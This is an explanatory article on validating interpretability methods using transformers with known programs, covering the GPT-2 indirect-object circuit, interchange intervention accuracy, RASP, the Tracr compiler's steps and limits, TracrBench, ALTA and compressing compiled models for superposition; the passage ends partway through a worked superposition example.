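# Testing interpretability methods on transformers whose program is known

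## Why interpretability methods need models whose program is known

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its output. Researchers measure the numbers inside the network, change some of them, and observe how the output changes to work out which parts do what. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a small branch of the field, researchers choose an algorithm, build a transformer that runs it, and test whether an interpretability method recovers the algorithm. Some write a program and compile it into the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Others train a network in the usual way but add penalties that force it to follow a chosen design.

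Researchers build transformers whose program is known because ordinary training doesn't produce a description of the algorithm the network runs. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure finds the weights. An interpretability method may then give a plausible explanation of the network, but researchers have nothing independent to check it against. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of transformers trained to follow known designs, points out that this also makes it hard to test the procedures used to check explanations. Such a procedure should accept true explanations and reject false ones, but for the models people care about, nobody knows which explanations are true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's unsolved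 problems.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which reads from them and adds to them. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream.

Each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between positions. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights. A last matrix, W, carries the average back into the residual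 stream. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of a key, the whole operation is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,V\,W$$

The grid A is the head's attention pattern. Each row gives how much one position draws on every other. The second kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), handles one position at a time, so it cannot bring in information from other positions. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (for instance, replacing every negative number with zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

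Components only add to the residual stream, so after any layer it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out a given task. The stream is harder to read under superposition, where the network stores more variables than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.

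Interpretability methods produce different kinds of claims about a model. Circuit discovery produces a claim about which subgraph performs a given task. Probing produces a claim about what information an internal vector contains, usually based on a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from that vector. Causal abstraction produces a claim that the network follows a stated algorithm, with particular parts of the network corresponding to the algorithm's variables.

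### A circuit found by hand

To learn whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output and see how the model's answer changes. The result depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant, in which case zeroing it disrupts computation unrelated to the information under study. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to means. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of reference set determines which information the experiment tests.

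Wang's team made the best-known attempt to find a circuit by hand in a model that nobody designed for the purpose. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One way to do this is to list the names, remove any that occurs twice and give the one left over. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Working backwards from the output, the team found 26 heads that implement roughly that procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. In their ablations, they replaced heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the task's own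 sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice.

The team measured the model's performance by how much higher a score (logit) it gives the right name than the wrong one, a gap that averages 3.56. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the average gap differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. This property is called faithfulness, but high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without several of the heads the team had identified, came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete.

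Knocking out all the heads that copy the name lowered the score by only 5%, because the model is redundant and other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. This redundancy led to a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads from both the circuit and the full model affect both similarly. The circuit passed when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes. But a greedy search for the worst case found sets where the circuit's and model's scores differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original score. By this hardest test, the circuit is incomplete, and the heads in those worst-case sets mostly form no group with an obvious meaning.

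Designers of automatic circuit-discovery methods nonetheless used this circuit as the ground truth. To test it, Gupta and colleagues resample-ablated the components of GPT-2 small one by one on 10,000 sentences from the task and recorded how often the model's answer was then wrong. As expected, the average was higher for components in the circuit (2.8%) than for components outside it (0.9%), but some components outside had larger effects than some inside. They also had to exclude the first MLP layer, whose ablation made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time, because Wang's team had concentrated on attention heads and the circuit does not label that layer.

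I would not read this as proof that the circuit is wrong.

A backup head belongs to the circuit even though it scores near zero when the other heads are intact. The median score outside the circuit is 0.8%, close to the 0.7% of cases in which Wang's team saw the untouched model prefer the wrong name, so most of those components probably do nothing. But if a discovery method reports one of the exceptions, it loses points, and nobody can tell whether the method or the reference circuit is wrong.

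Published descriptions of what each component does are even less reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to repeat six published circuit analyses and compared its conclusions with the human ones. One analysis had labelled a head in the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before. Over 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token its highest attention weight in only 42% of cases. When the analyst is a language model, it may also have memorised the published answers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, so its agreement with the human answer could reflect recall instead of experiment.

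### Interchange interventions

Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. To test what it represents, researchers start from a candidate program and use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input while setting one of its internal variables to the value it takes on a source input. This is the same operation as resample ablation, but researchers also make the same swap on the matching variable of the program and check whether the program and the network then give the same output.

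The share of swaps on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. In the definition that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{II}(P, b, s, v) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{II}(N, b, s, \Pi(v))\big)\Big]$$

X is the set of inputs, b is the base and s is the source. P is the program and v is one of its variables. N is the network, and Π(v) is the part of it that the researcher has matched to v. II is the output after the intervention, and κ translates the network's output into the program's terms. The bracket equals 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. When there are many possible inputs, researchers sample pairs of b and s.

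In an example from the same paper, a tiny network computes logical AND on two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden unit holds 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and its second holds 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network returns true when the two units add up to more than 1. The candidate program has one variable for each input and returns true when both are true. When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping the first variable gives the program 1 and 1, so it returns true. The same swap gives the network 0.45 from the source and 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it returns false. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables, and the network and program disagree on 6 of the 32 swaps. The IIA is therefore 81.25%, even though the network gets all four possible inputs right.

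A network can give the right output on every input and still not work the way the program does. A probe would miss this difference, because the first unit is at least 0.45 when the first input is 1 and at most 0.05 when it is 0, so a classifier could read that input off the unit without error. Geiger and colleagues point out more generally that nothing guarantees that information found by a probe plays a causal role in the network's behaviour.

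Networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats IIA as a matter of degree. But a middling score on a trained network is hard to interpret, because the proposed program may be wrong, the researcher may have matched a variable of the right program to the wrong part of the network, or the network may follow no neat program. A researcher who already knows the network's program can tell these cases apart.

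### Writing the answer first

Earlier experiments on image classifiers built in a known answer to test attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to the classifier's decision. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into scenes, so that they knew the objects mattered more to a network trained to name objects than to one trained to name scenes. They found that some methods were more prone than others to mark unimportant pixels as important. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. Attribution methods exposed the classifier's reliance on the background but could not reliably pick out training images with wrong labels. Experiments like these give researchers a known fact about the input,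 but not the steps the network computes from it. Testing an explanation of those steps requires a network whose steps are known, and building one takes a language for writing algorithms that a transformer can run.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language whose operations match what attention and MLP layers can do. Its basic objects are sequence operations, functions that take the input sequence and return another sequence of the same length. The operation `tokens` returns the input itself, and `indices` returns the positions, counting from 0. On the input "hello", `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Elementwise operations, which an MLP can compute, change each entry on its own, so `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

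The operations `select` and `aggregate` move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a selector, a grid with a 1 wherever the condition holds. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced a compiler for RASP, gives an example with a three-token input. The keys are the indices 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 0, 2, and the condition is that the key is smaller than the query.

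| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

`aggregate` then takes this grid and a sequence of values, say 10, 20, 30, and averages the selected values in each row. The top row selects only the 10. The middle row selects nothing, so it gets the default value, 0. The bottom row selects 10 and 20, whose average is 15. The output is 10, 0, 15. The grid acts as an attention pattern, with each row's weight spread evenly over the positions it selects.

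Longer programs chain these pieces, and the chain determines how many layers a transformer needs. To reverse a sequence, each position has to fetch the token equally far from the other end, so it needs to know the length of the input. RASP gets the length by averaging, at every position, a sequence with a 1 at the start and 0 everywhere else. With n tokens the average is 1/n, and an elementwise step inverts it to get n. The averaging uses one attention head, and the fetching uses a second head in a later layer. RASP has limits that follow from the transformer architecture. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input. Weiss's team also say they do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

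Training a transformer on a task that has a known RASP program does not ensure that it learns that program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, each with the number of layers and heads that the program called for. On seven tasks the best network passed 99.5% accuracy, but they recorded a full match between the learned attention patterns and the program's on only one, which was counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker. On reversal, the second layer fetched tokens as the program does, but the first layer seemed to work out the length in some other way. On sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program needs still averaged 99.0%, apparently by counting each distinct token and then writing the tokens out in order, which works when there are few distinct tokens.

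Knowing a network's task doesn't tell us which algorithm it uses. On three of the harder tasks, the same team added a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, and the networks learned patterns close to the intended ones while still scoring above 99%. The team translated RASP programs only into a layout, meaning how many heads each layer has and what each head attends to. Lindner and colleagues automated the remaining step of filling in the weights.

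## How Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights

A Tracr user writes a program in a version of RASP that runs inside Python, lists the tokens that the input may contain, and sets the maximum input length. The compiler uses these to compute every weight of a transformer that runs the program, with no training. DeepMind's guide to the code has an example program that reverses a sequence, with 1, 2 and 3 as the allowed tokens and a maximum length of five. On the input 1, 2, 3, the compiled model returns 3, 2, 1.

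Lindner and colleagues explain the compiler mostly through a smaller program, `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line produces 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 everywhere else. The second line builds a selector that, for each position, picks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the ones and zeros over the picked positions, which gives the fraction of those tokens that are "x".

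### The six steps

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and an arrow from each variable to the operations that read it. In `frac_prevs`, arrows run from `tokens` to `is_x`, from `indices` to `prevs`, and from both `is_x` and `prevs` to the final node.

In the second step, the compiler works out which values each variable can take. If the only tokens are "x" and "y" and inputs have at most three tokens, then `indices` can be 0, 1 or 2, `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. These lists are finite because the vocabulary and the input length are finite and the program is deterministic. The compiler builds them with simple rules that include every possible value but sometimes also include one that cannot occur.

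The lists determine how much space each variable needs in the residual stream. Tracr has two ways to store a variable. The categorical encoding, which is the default, gives every possible value its own dimension and stores the current value as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that value's dimension and 0 in the rest. In the small example, the index 1 becomes (0, 1, 0). The numerical encoding stores the number itself in a single dimension. It is more compact, and averages require it because the average of the one-hot vectors for 0 and 2 is (½, 0, ½), which doesn't encode any value. But a head's queries and keys have to be one-hot, for a reason explained with the attention formula below.

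The third step translates each node into a block of weights, independently of the others. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. When the variables are categorical, the MLP works as a lookup table. Each possible input value activates its own hidden unit, and the unit's outgoing weights write the matching output. An operation that reads two categorical variables needs a hidden unit for every pair of values, so two variables with ten values each need 100 units. When the input is numerical, the first half of the MLP sorts the number into narrow buckets and the second half writes the output for each bucket. Since the possible numbers are already known, the compiler can place the buckets around them and keep the error small.

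The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and each block must come after every block whose output it reads. Finding the smallest model that satisfies these constraints is a hard combinatorial problem, so the compiler instead measures the longest path from the input to each node and then merges blocks that can run in parallel. The resulting order is always valid but sometimes uses more layers than the program needs.

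In `frac_prevs`, the MLP that computes `is_x` has to come before the head that averages it, but the architecture starts with an attention layer and ends with an MLP. The compiled model therefore has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. `pair_balance` subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. It uses `frac_prevs` twice, but merging lets the two copies run in parallel, so the compiled model has no more layers than the one for `frac_prevs` alone.

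In the fifth step, the compiler lays out the residual stream. It gives every variable its own block of dimensions, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves that block through the whole network even if only one layer uses it. A compiled model therefore has no superposition, although Lindner's team also trained compressed versions whose variables share dimensions. Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as `is_x` or `indices:2`.

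The sixth step turns the Craft description into ordinary weight matrices. The compiler combines parallel blocks into single layers, splits each head into its query, key, value and output matrices, and determines the model's depth and width. This produces a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most language models, but without layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The compiler keeps the labels, so a researcher can tell which variables each layer reads and which one it writes.

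### How a head carries out a selector

A selector is a grid of ones and zeros, but a transformer's softmax never gives a position an attention weight of exactly zero. The attention weights also always sum to one, even when the selector picks nothing. Tracr handles both problems when it builds the head's weight matrices.

The product of a head's query matrix and its key matrix is a single matrix, written W_QK. (It includes the division by the square root of the key length.) If q is the residual-stream vector at the position that the head is updating and k is the vector at another position, the attention score between them is qᵀ W_QK k. Tracr sets this matrix to

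$$W_{QK} = T^{-1}\left(\tilde{W}_{QK} + W_{BOS}\right), \qquad W_{BOS} = \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^\top$$

The first term, W̃_QK, contains the selector's condition. It has a 1 for every pair of query value and key value that meets the condition, and 0 for every other pair. For `prevs` with three positions, the relevant part is

| | key index 0 | key index 1 | key index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
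| query index 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| query index 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| query index 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying this grid by a one-hot query and a one-hot key selects a single cell, so the compiler can implement any condition on the two by filling in the cells. If the query and key were plain numbers, the score would be linear in the key, and no choice of weights would make a head pick the middle one of three values.

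The second term concerns the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), which Tracr places before every input. The residual stream has one dimension, `one`, that always holds 1, and another, `tokens:bos`, that holds 1 only at the BOS position. W_BOS connects the two, so every query gives BOS the score β. Normally β is ½, which is between the score of a token that meets the condition (1) and the score of a token that doesn't (0).

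The scaling factor T⁻¹, 100 by default, turns these scores into 100 for selected tokens, 50 for BOS and 0 for unselected tokens. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so a score of 100 gets e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times the weight of a score of 50. If the selector picks any tokens, they share practically all the weight equally. If it picks none, BOS outweighs the other tokens by the same factor and gets practically all the weight. Without the scaling, if there were three selected tokens, one unselected token and BOS, the unselected token would get 9% of the weight.

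The case with no selected token matters because RASP programs use it freely. In the earlier example with keys 0, 1, 2 and values 10, 20, 30, the query 0 selected nothing, so the output was the default, 0. Without BOS, all three keys would have the same score, so the softmax would weight them equally and the head would output the average value, 20. With BOS, the head instead reads the value at the BOS position, which is 0.

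### The fraction of previous x's

Lindner and colleagues run the compiled `frac_prevs` model on the input x, a, c, x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, twelve of which hold the input. Six of these encode the token (a, b, c, x, BOS or padding), five encode the position, and one is the constant `one`. The other two, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, start at zero and hold the program's own variables.

The first attention layer changes nothing. The first MLP reads the token dimensions and writes 1 into `is_x` at both positions that contain "x". The second attention layer then does the selecting and averaging together. At the third token, c, the calculation is

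| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| weight | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are exact to about twenty decimal places. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes 1/3 into the `frac_prevs` dimension. Across the four tokens, it writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The last MLP does nothing, and the model's output is read from `frac_prevs`.

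A correct explanation of this model should therefore identify one MLP that detects "x" and one head that averages over earlier positions. An explanation that assigns a function to the first attention layer is wrong. The labelled activations make this easy to see, so few people would need an interpretability method here.

### Counting and sorting

The second example, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of distinct numbers. The idea is to count, for each number, how many others are smaller. That count is the number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0. The first two lines of the program do the counting:

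```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
```

`selector_width` returns the number of ones in each row of a selector. A softmax head cannot easily count, because it averages. Weiss and colleagues derived the operation from the rest of RASP, but Tracr has a shorter way that uses BOS. It builds a head with β = 1, so that BOS has the same score as the selected tokens. If the selector picks w tokens, then w + 1 positions share the weight and each gets 1/(1 + w). The head averages the `tokens:bos` dimension, which is 1 at BOS and 0 elsewhere, so its output is simply the weight on BOS:

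$$x = \frac{1}{1+w} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{1}{x} - 1$$

The MLP in the same layer applies the second formula and writes the count as a one-hot vector. On the input 3, 5, 4, 2 that Lindner's team use, the steps are

| token | smaller tokens (w) | weight on BOS (x) | count from the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The remaining lines move the numbers into place:

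```
sel_sort = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sort = aggregate(sel_sort, tokens)
```

In the second attention layer, position 0 attends to the token whose count is 0, which is the 2. Positions 1, 2 and 3 attend to the 3, the 4 and the 5, respectively. Each position attends to exactly one token, so the head can copy a one-hot vector without averaging. Tracr allows categorical values only in heads of this kind.

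The model needs 25 dimensions to sort up to five numbers. Seven encode tokens, five encode positions and one is the constant. The program's own variables take the other twelve, including five for the sorted output and six for `target_pos`, one for each count from 0 to 5. The program never uses the dimension for 5, because no number in a list of five can have five smaller ones.

Lindner et al. print the first line of this program with ≤ where the lines above have <. With ≤, every number would also count itself, so all the counts would be one too high, position 0 would find no match, and the largest number would drop out of the list. The library of example programs that DeepMind released with the compiler uses <, which gives the right order. Anyone who took the program from the paper and the weights from the library would be checking their results against a slightly wrong program.

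### What RASP had to give up

Tracr's version of RASP differs from the original in that the programmer has to mark which variables are numerical, and a BOS token is mandatory. Only selectors with one key variable and one query variable compile. The original language also lets a programmer join selectors with "and", "or" and "not", which Tracr supports only in simple cases.

The compiler could implement two of the three. For "not", it could replace the condition with its opposite. For "and", it could add the two conditions' W̃_QK matrices, so that a token scores 2 if it meets both conditions and 1 if it meets only one. If BOS scores 1½, then after scaling the head attends to exactly the tokens that meet both.

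Summing the two matrices does not implement "or", which should give equal attention to tokens that meet one condition and tokens that meet both. The sum gives them scores of 1 and 2, and after scaling by 100, a token that meets both conditions gets e¹⁰⁰ times the attention weight of a token that meets one. If any token meets both, the head therefore puts almost no attention on tokens that meet only one.

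Lindner and colleagues prove that in general no other choice of weights avoids this. Suppose the two selectors, A and B, each read their own key and query variables, stored in separate dimensions. The attention score is a sum of terms, each combining one part of the query with one part of the key.

When condition B holds for a query and a set of keys, "A or B" holds whatever the values of A's variables, so all these keys must have the same score. This must be true for every value of A's query variable, so replacing one value of A's key variable with another changes the score by an amount that does not depend on A's query variable.

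When B does not hold for a query and a set of keys, "A or B" is the same as A, so the head should pick exactly the keys that A picks. But swapping one A-key for another changes the score by an amount that doesn't depend on A's query, so the keys rank in the same order for every query. The head can therefore pick only one fixed set of keys or none, depending on the query.

Some selectors have this form, for instance "the query is a comma and the key is a name". `prevs` does not, because position 1 must select two keys and position 2 must select three. Unless one of the conditions never varies, "or" can work only if both selectors have this form, and the proof doesn't establish whether it works even then.

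A programmer can often avoid the problem. If both selectors read the same key variable and the same query variable, one selector can test both conditions. For example, a single "smaller or equal" selector can replace separate "smaller" and "equal" selectors. Otherwise, an MLP can first build a combined variable whose values are pairs. This makes the model larger because the numbers of dimensions multiply, so two variables of ten values each produce one of 100. Lindner's team chose not to automate this step. Automating it would also have broken the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the model, which is much of what makes a compiled model useful as an answer key.

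Sorting a list with repeated numbers is an example of this workaround. Weiss's program breaks ties with an "or". DeepMind's library instead adds a fraction of its position to each number, so that no two are equal, and then runs `sort_unique`. With a maximum length of five, the list 2, 4, 1, 2 gets the sorting keys 2, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6, and the output is 1, 2, 2, 4. The keys have to be one-hot, so five possible numbers at five positions require 25 dimensions, one for each possible key. With workarounds like this, Lindner's team compiled a program for every task in Weiss's paper.

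Tracr can compile a program incorrectly without giving an error message. In *Invalid compilation caused by categorical Aggregate with default=None*, a report on the compiler's issue tracker, the user langosco found that this can happen when a program contains several `aggregate` operations on categorical variables. The likely cause is again an empty selection. In the RASP program, an empty selection gives `None`, which passes unchanged through later steps. In the compiled model it becomes a zero, which later layers use in their calculations. DeepMind archived the code repository on 10 April 2025, so it no longer accepts changes. Researchers should check a newly compiled model's outputs against the program's before using the model as a reference.

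### Where the programs come from

DeepMind's library holds only a dozen or so programs, including ones that reverse a sequence, count how often each token occurs, sort by frequency and check that brackets balance. Writing more is slow because RASP has no loops over the input, so programmers have to rethink familiar algorithms. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried using language models to write them.

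They chose 121 simple tasks, partly from suggestions by language models, and asked a version of GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each. A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors and match a Python function, which the researchers wrote by hand, on 1,000 random inputs of up to ten tokens. It also had to pass Tracr's validator, which looks for programs that do not convert faithfully, and compile successfully. Finally, the compiled transformer had to agree with the program on the same 1,000 inputs. The last check would catch errors of the `None` kind if some test input triggered them.

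GPT-4 got 49 of the 121 right, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. They then put 20 of the programs into the prompt as examples and tested several models on the other 101, with up to five attempts per task. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with 57 correct programs. The same model solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so the difficulty was with RASP, which the researchers suggest is rare in training data. The programs it got right were mostly easy ones, and when programs were weighted by their number of RASP operations, it scored 0.29 out of 1. These results are for 2024 models.

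The 121 programs in the finished collection vary widely. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Roughly a third of the tasks change each token without using any other token, for instance by doubling it or taking its square root. These programs need no attention head, so they are of little use for testing whether a method can find the right heads.

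A compiled model also reproduces any mistakes in its program. For example, Thurnherr and Scheurer print a program that tests whether a number is prime by trying divisors from 2 up to, but not including, half the number. There are no divisors to try for 1 and 4, so the program classifies both as prime. For positive whole numbers, an interpretability method that gave the description "prime, or equal to 1 or 4" would be correct, but a grader who relied on the task's name would mark it wrong.

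Other researchers have generated RASP programs at random, by recombining a few basic operations, to train networks that translate weights back into programs. This produces many models, but Thurnherr and Scheurer object that random programs are often hard to understand and resemble no realistic algorithm. The hand-checked set of 121 programs is still in use. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses it along with another set of 86.

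### ALTA and later compilers

Tracr's lookup tables become a serious limit when an operation reads many variables at once, because a table over N variables with K values each needs up to Kᴺ hidden units. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that replace the table with a list of rules. Each rule gives conditions and the change to make when they all hold, and the compiler creates one hidden unit per rule. For a rule with four conditions, the unit adds up the four matching one-hot dimensions and subtracts 3. The result is 1 when all four conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise, and the MLP clips negative values to 0. The unit's outgoing weights remove the old value of the variable and write the new one. Combinations of values that no rule covers need no hidden units.

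ALTA also has loops, which RASP lacks. All layers of an ALTA model share the same weights, so each layer runs one iteration of the loop, and the model can stop when a variable is set to show that it has finished. One example program computes parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first is marked as done. In every layer, a position that is not yet done but whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit and marks itself done.

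On the input 1, 0, 1, the first layer computes the final value at the second position, which is 1. The second layer computes the final value at the third position, which is 0 because the sequence contains an even number of ones. The MLP uses seven rules in total.

ALTA's largest example program solves SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, too many for a lookup table, yet the compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units. In exchange, the model needs up to 512 layers for the longest commands. Shaw and colleagues mostly used the compiler to study which algorithms a transformer can run and learn, and they mention testing interpretability tools as a possible later use. Like Tracr, ALTA uses all-or-nothing selectors and leaves out layer normalisation.

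*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) further shrinks the transformers that ALTA compiles, for instance by storing a yes-or-no variable in one dimension instead of two.

Tracr and ALTA both keep variables in separate dimensions, and a few newer compilers relax this or other simplifications. *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* (Rousell) describes TLang, in which the programmer writes individual heads and neurons and may choose a direction for each variable. Directions can therefore overlap, giving the model superposition from the start. Like many current language models, TLang uses rotary position encoding, which makes a head's scores depend on the distance between two tokens. Rousell compiled idealised versions of two circuits that researchers had found in trained models, including the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 small. That circuit's status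 as ground truth is in doubt in GPT-2 small but not in the compiled version, although the compiled version contains only the parts that Rousell wrote down.

Another line of work inserts a program into a pretrained language model. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) starts with a Tracr model and trains a pretrained model, layer by layer, to reproduce the compiled model's internal variables. Because the transfer uses gradient descent, the result lacks the certainty that comes with compiled weights. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) avoids training and writes exact circuits directly into a pretrained model. Its related-work section explains that Tracr's own output would not fit there because recent architectures lack three things Tracr relies on: constant terms in the MLPs, a fixed code for each position, and a residual stream that no layer rescales.

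*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) goes further and compiles a small trained network into extra layers of a larger language model. It builds on a compiler that had put a simple processor into a version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model. Interpretability methods could be tested on such hybrids, but their results could be checked only for the inserted circuit, because the rest of the model is unexplained.

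The newest approach has language models write the weights directly, without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received the description and source code of a game and wrote the weights of a network that plays it. They seem to have devised a set of rules first and then translated the rules into weights. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The same models scored higher when they wrote ordinary code. Networks made this way could also serve as test cases, but the evidence for how they work is weaker than for a Tracr model, because it consists of the language model's notes on its design, which someone would still have to check against the weights.

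## Compressing compiled models so that variables share dimensions

Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so a compiled model has no superposition. Trained networks probably reuse dimensions for several variables, which makes them much harder to interpret. An interpretability method that succeeds on a compiled model may only be reading one dimension at a time, in which case it would fail on a trained model.

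To make variables overlap, the residual stream needs fewer dimensions than the program uses. Rotating the stream would spread each variable across several dimensions and hide the labels, but the variables would still be perpendicular to each other, so a method that found the right rotation would recover them exactly.

### One projection for every layer

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model with a single matrix W, which has D rows and d columns. D is the width of the compiled residual stream and d is the smaller, compressed width. When a layer writes to the stream, the model multiplies the layer's D output numbers by W and adds the resulting d numbers to the stream. When a layer reads, the model multiplies the stream by Wᵀ to get D numbers back. Every layer uses the same W, and the layers' own weights stay frozen, so training changes only W.

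Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{i}\big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

Here f is the compiled model and f̂ is the compressed one. The output loss compares their final answers, using cross-entropy when the answer is a category and squared error when it is a number. The layer loss compares h and ĥ, the outputs of layer i in the two models, for every layer. It is meant to keep the compressed model computing the same intermediate results, because the model could otherwise reach the right answer through a different computation. Training takes 300,000 steps and runs for one to four hours on two processor cores.

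Lindner's team could have trained a separate projection for each layer, or trained the layers' own weights as well. Either change would let training adjust more parameters, which might make the model more realistic, but the model's computation could then more easily depart from the program.

### Three values in two dimensions

When a layer reads a vector x that has passed through the compressed stream, it gets xWWᵀ instead of x. The D-by-D matrix WWᵀ shows how much compression distorts what the layers read. Each row of W is the direction that represents one original dimension, and each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two of these directions. With no distortion, WWᵀ would be the identity matrix, which requires all D directions to be mutually perpendicular. That is impossible when d is smaller than D, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions.

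Lindner's team labels this matrix WᵀW, but with the shapes they give for W, that product would be d by d. The label probably comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced a small model for studying overlap. In that model, W has d rows and D columns.

Suppose a variable has three possible values, each with its own dimension, and W has to fit them into two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so a layer that reads the variable gets:

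| stored value | reading for 0 | reading for 1 | reading for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

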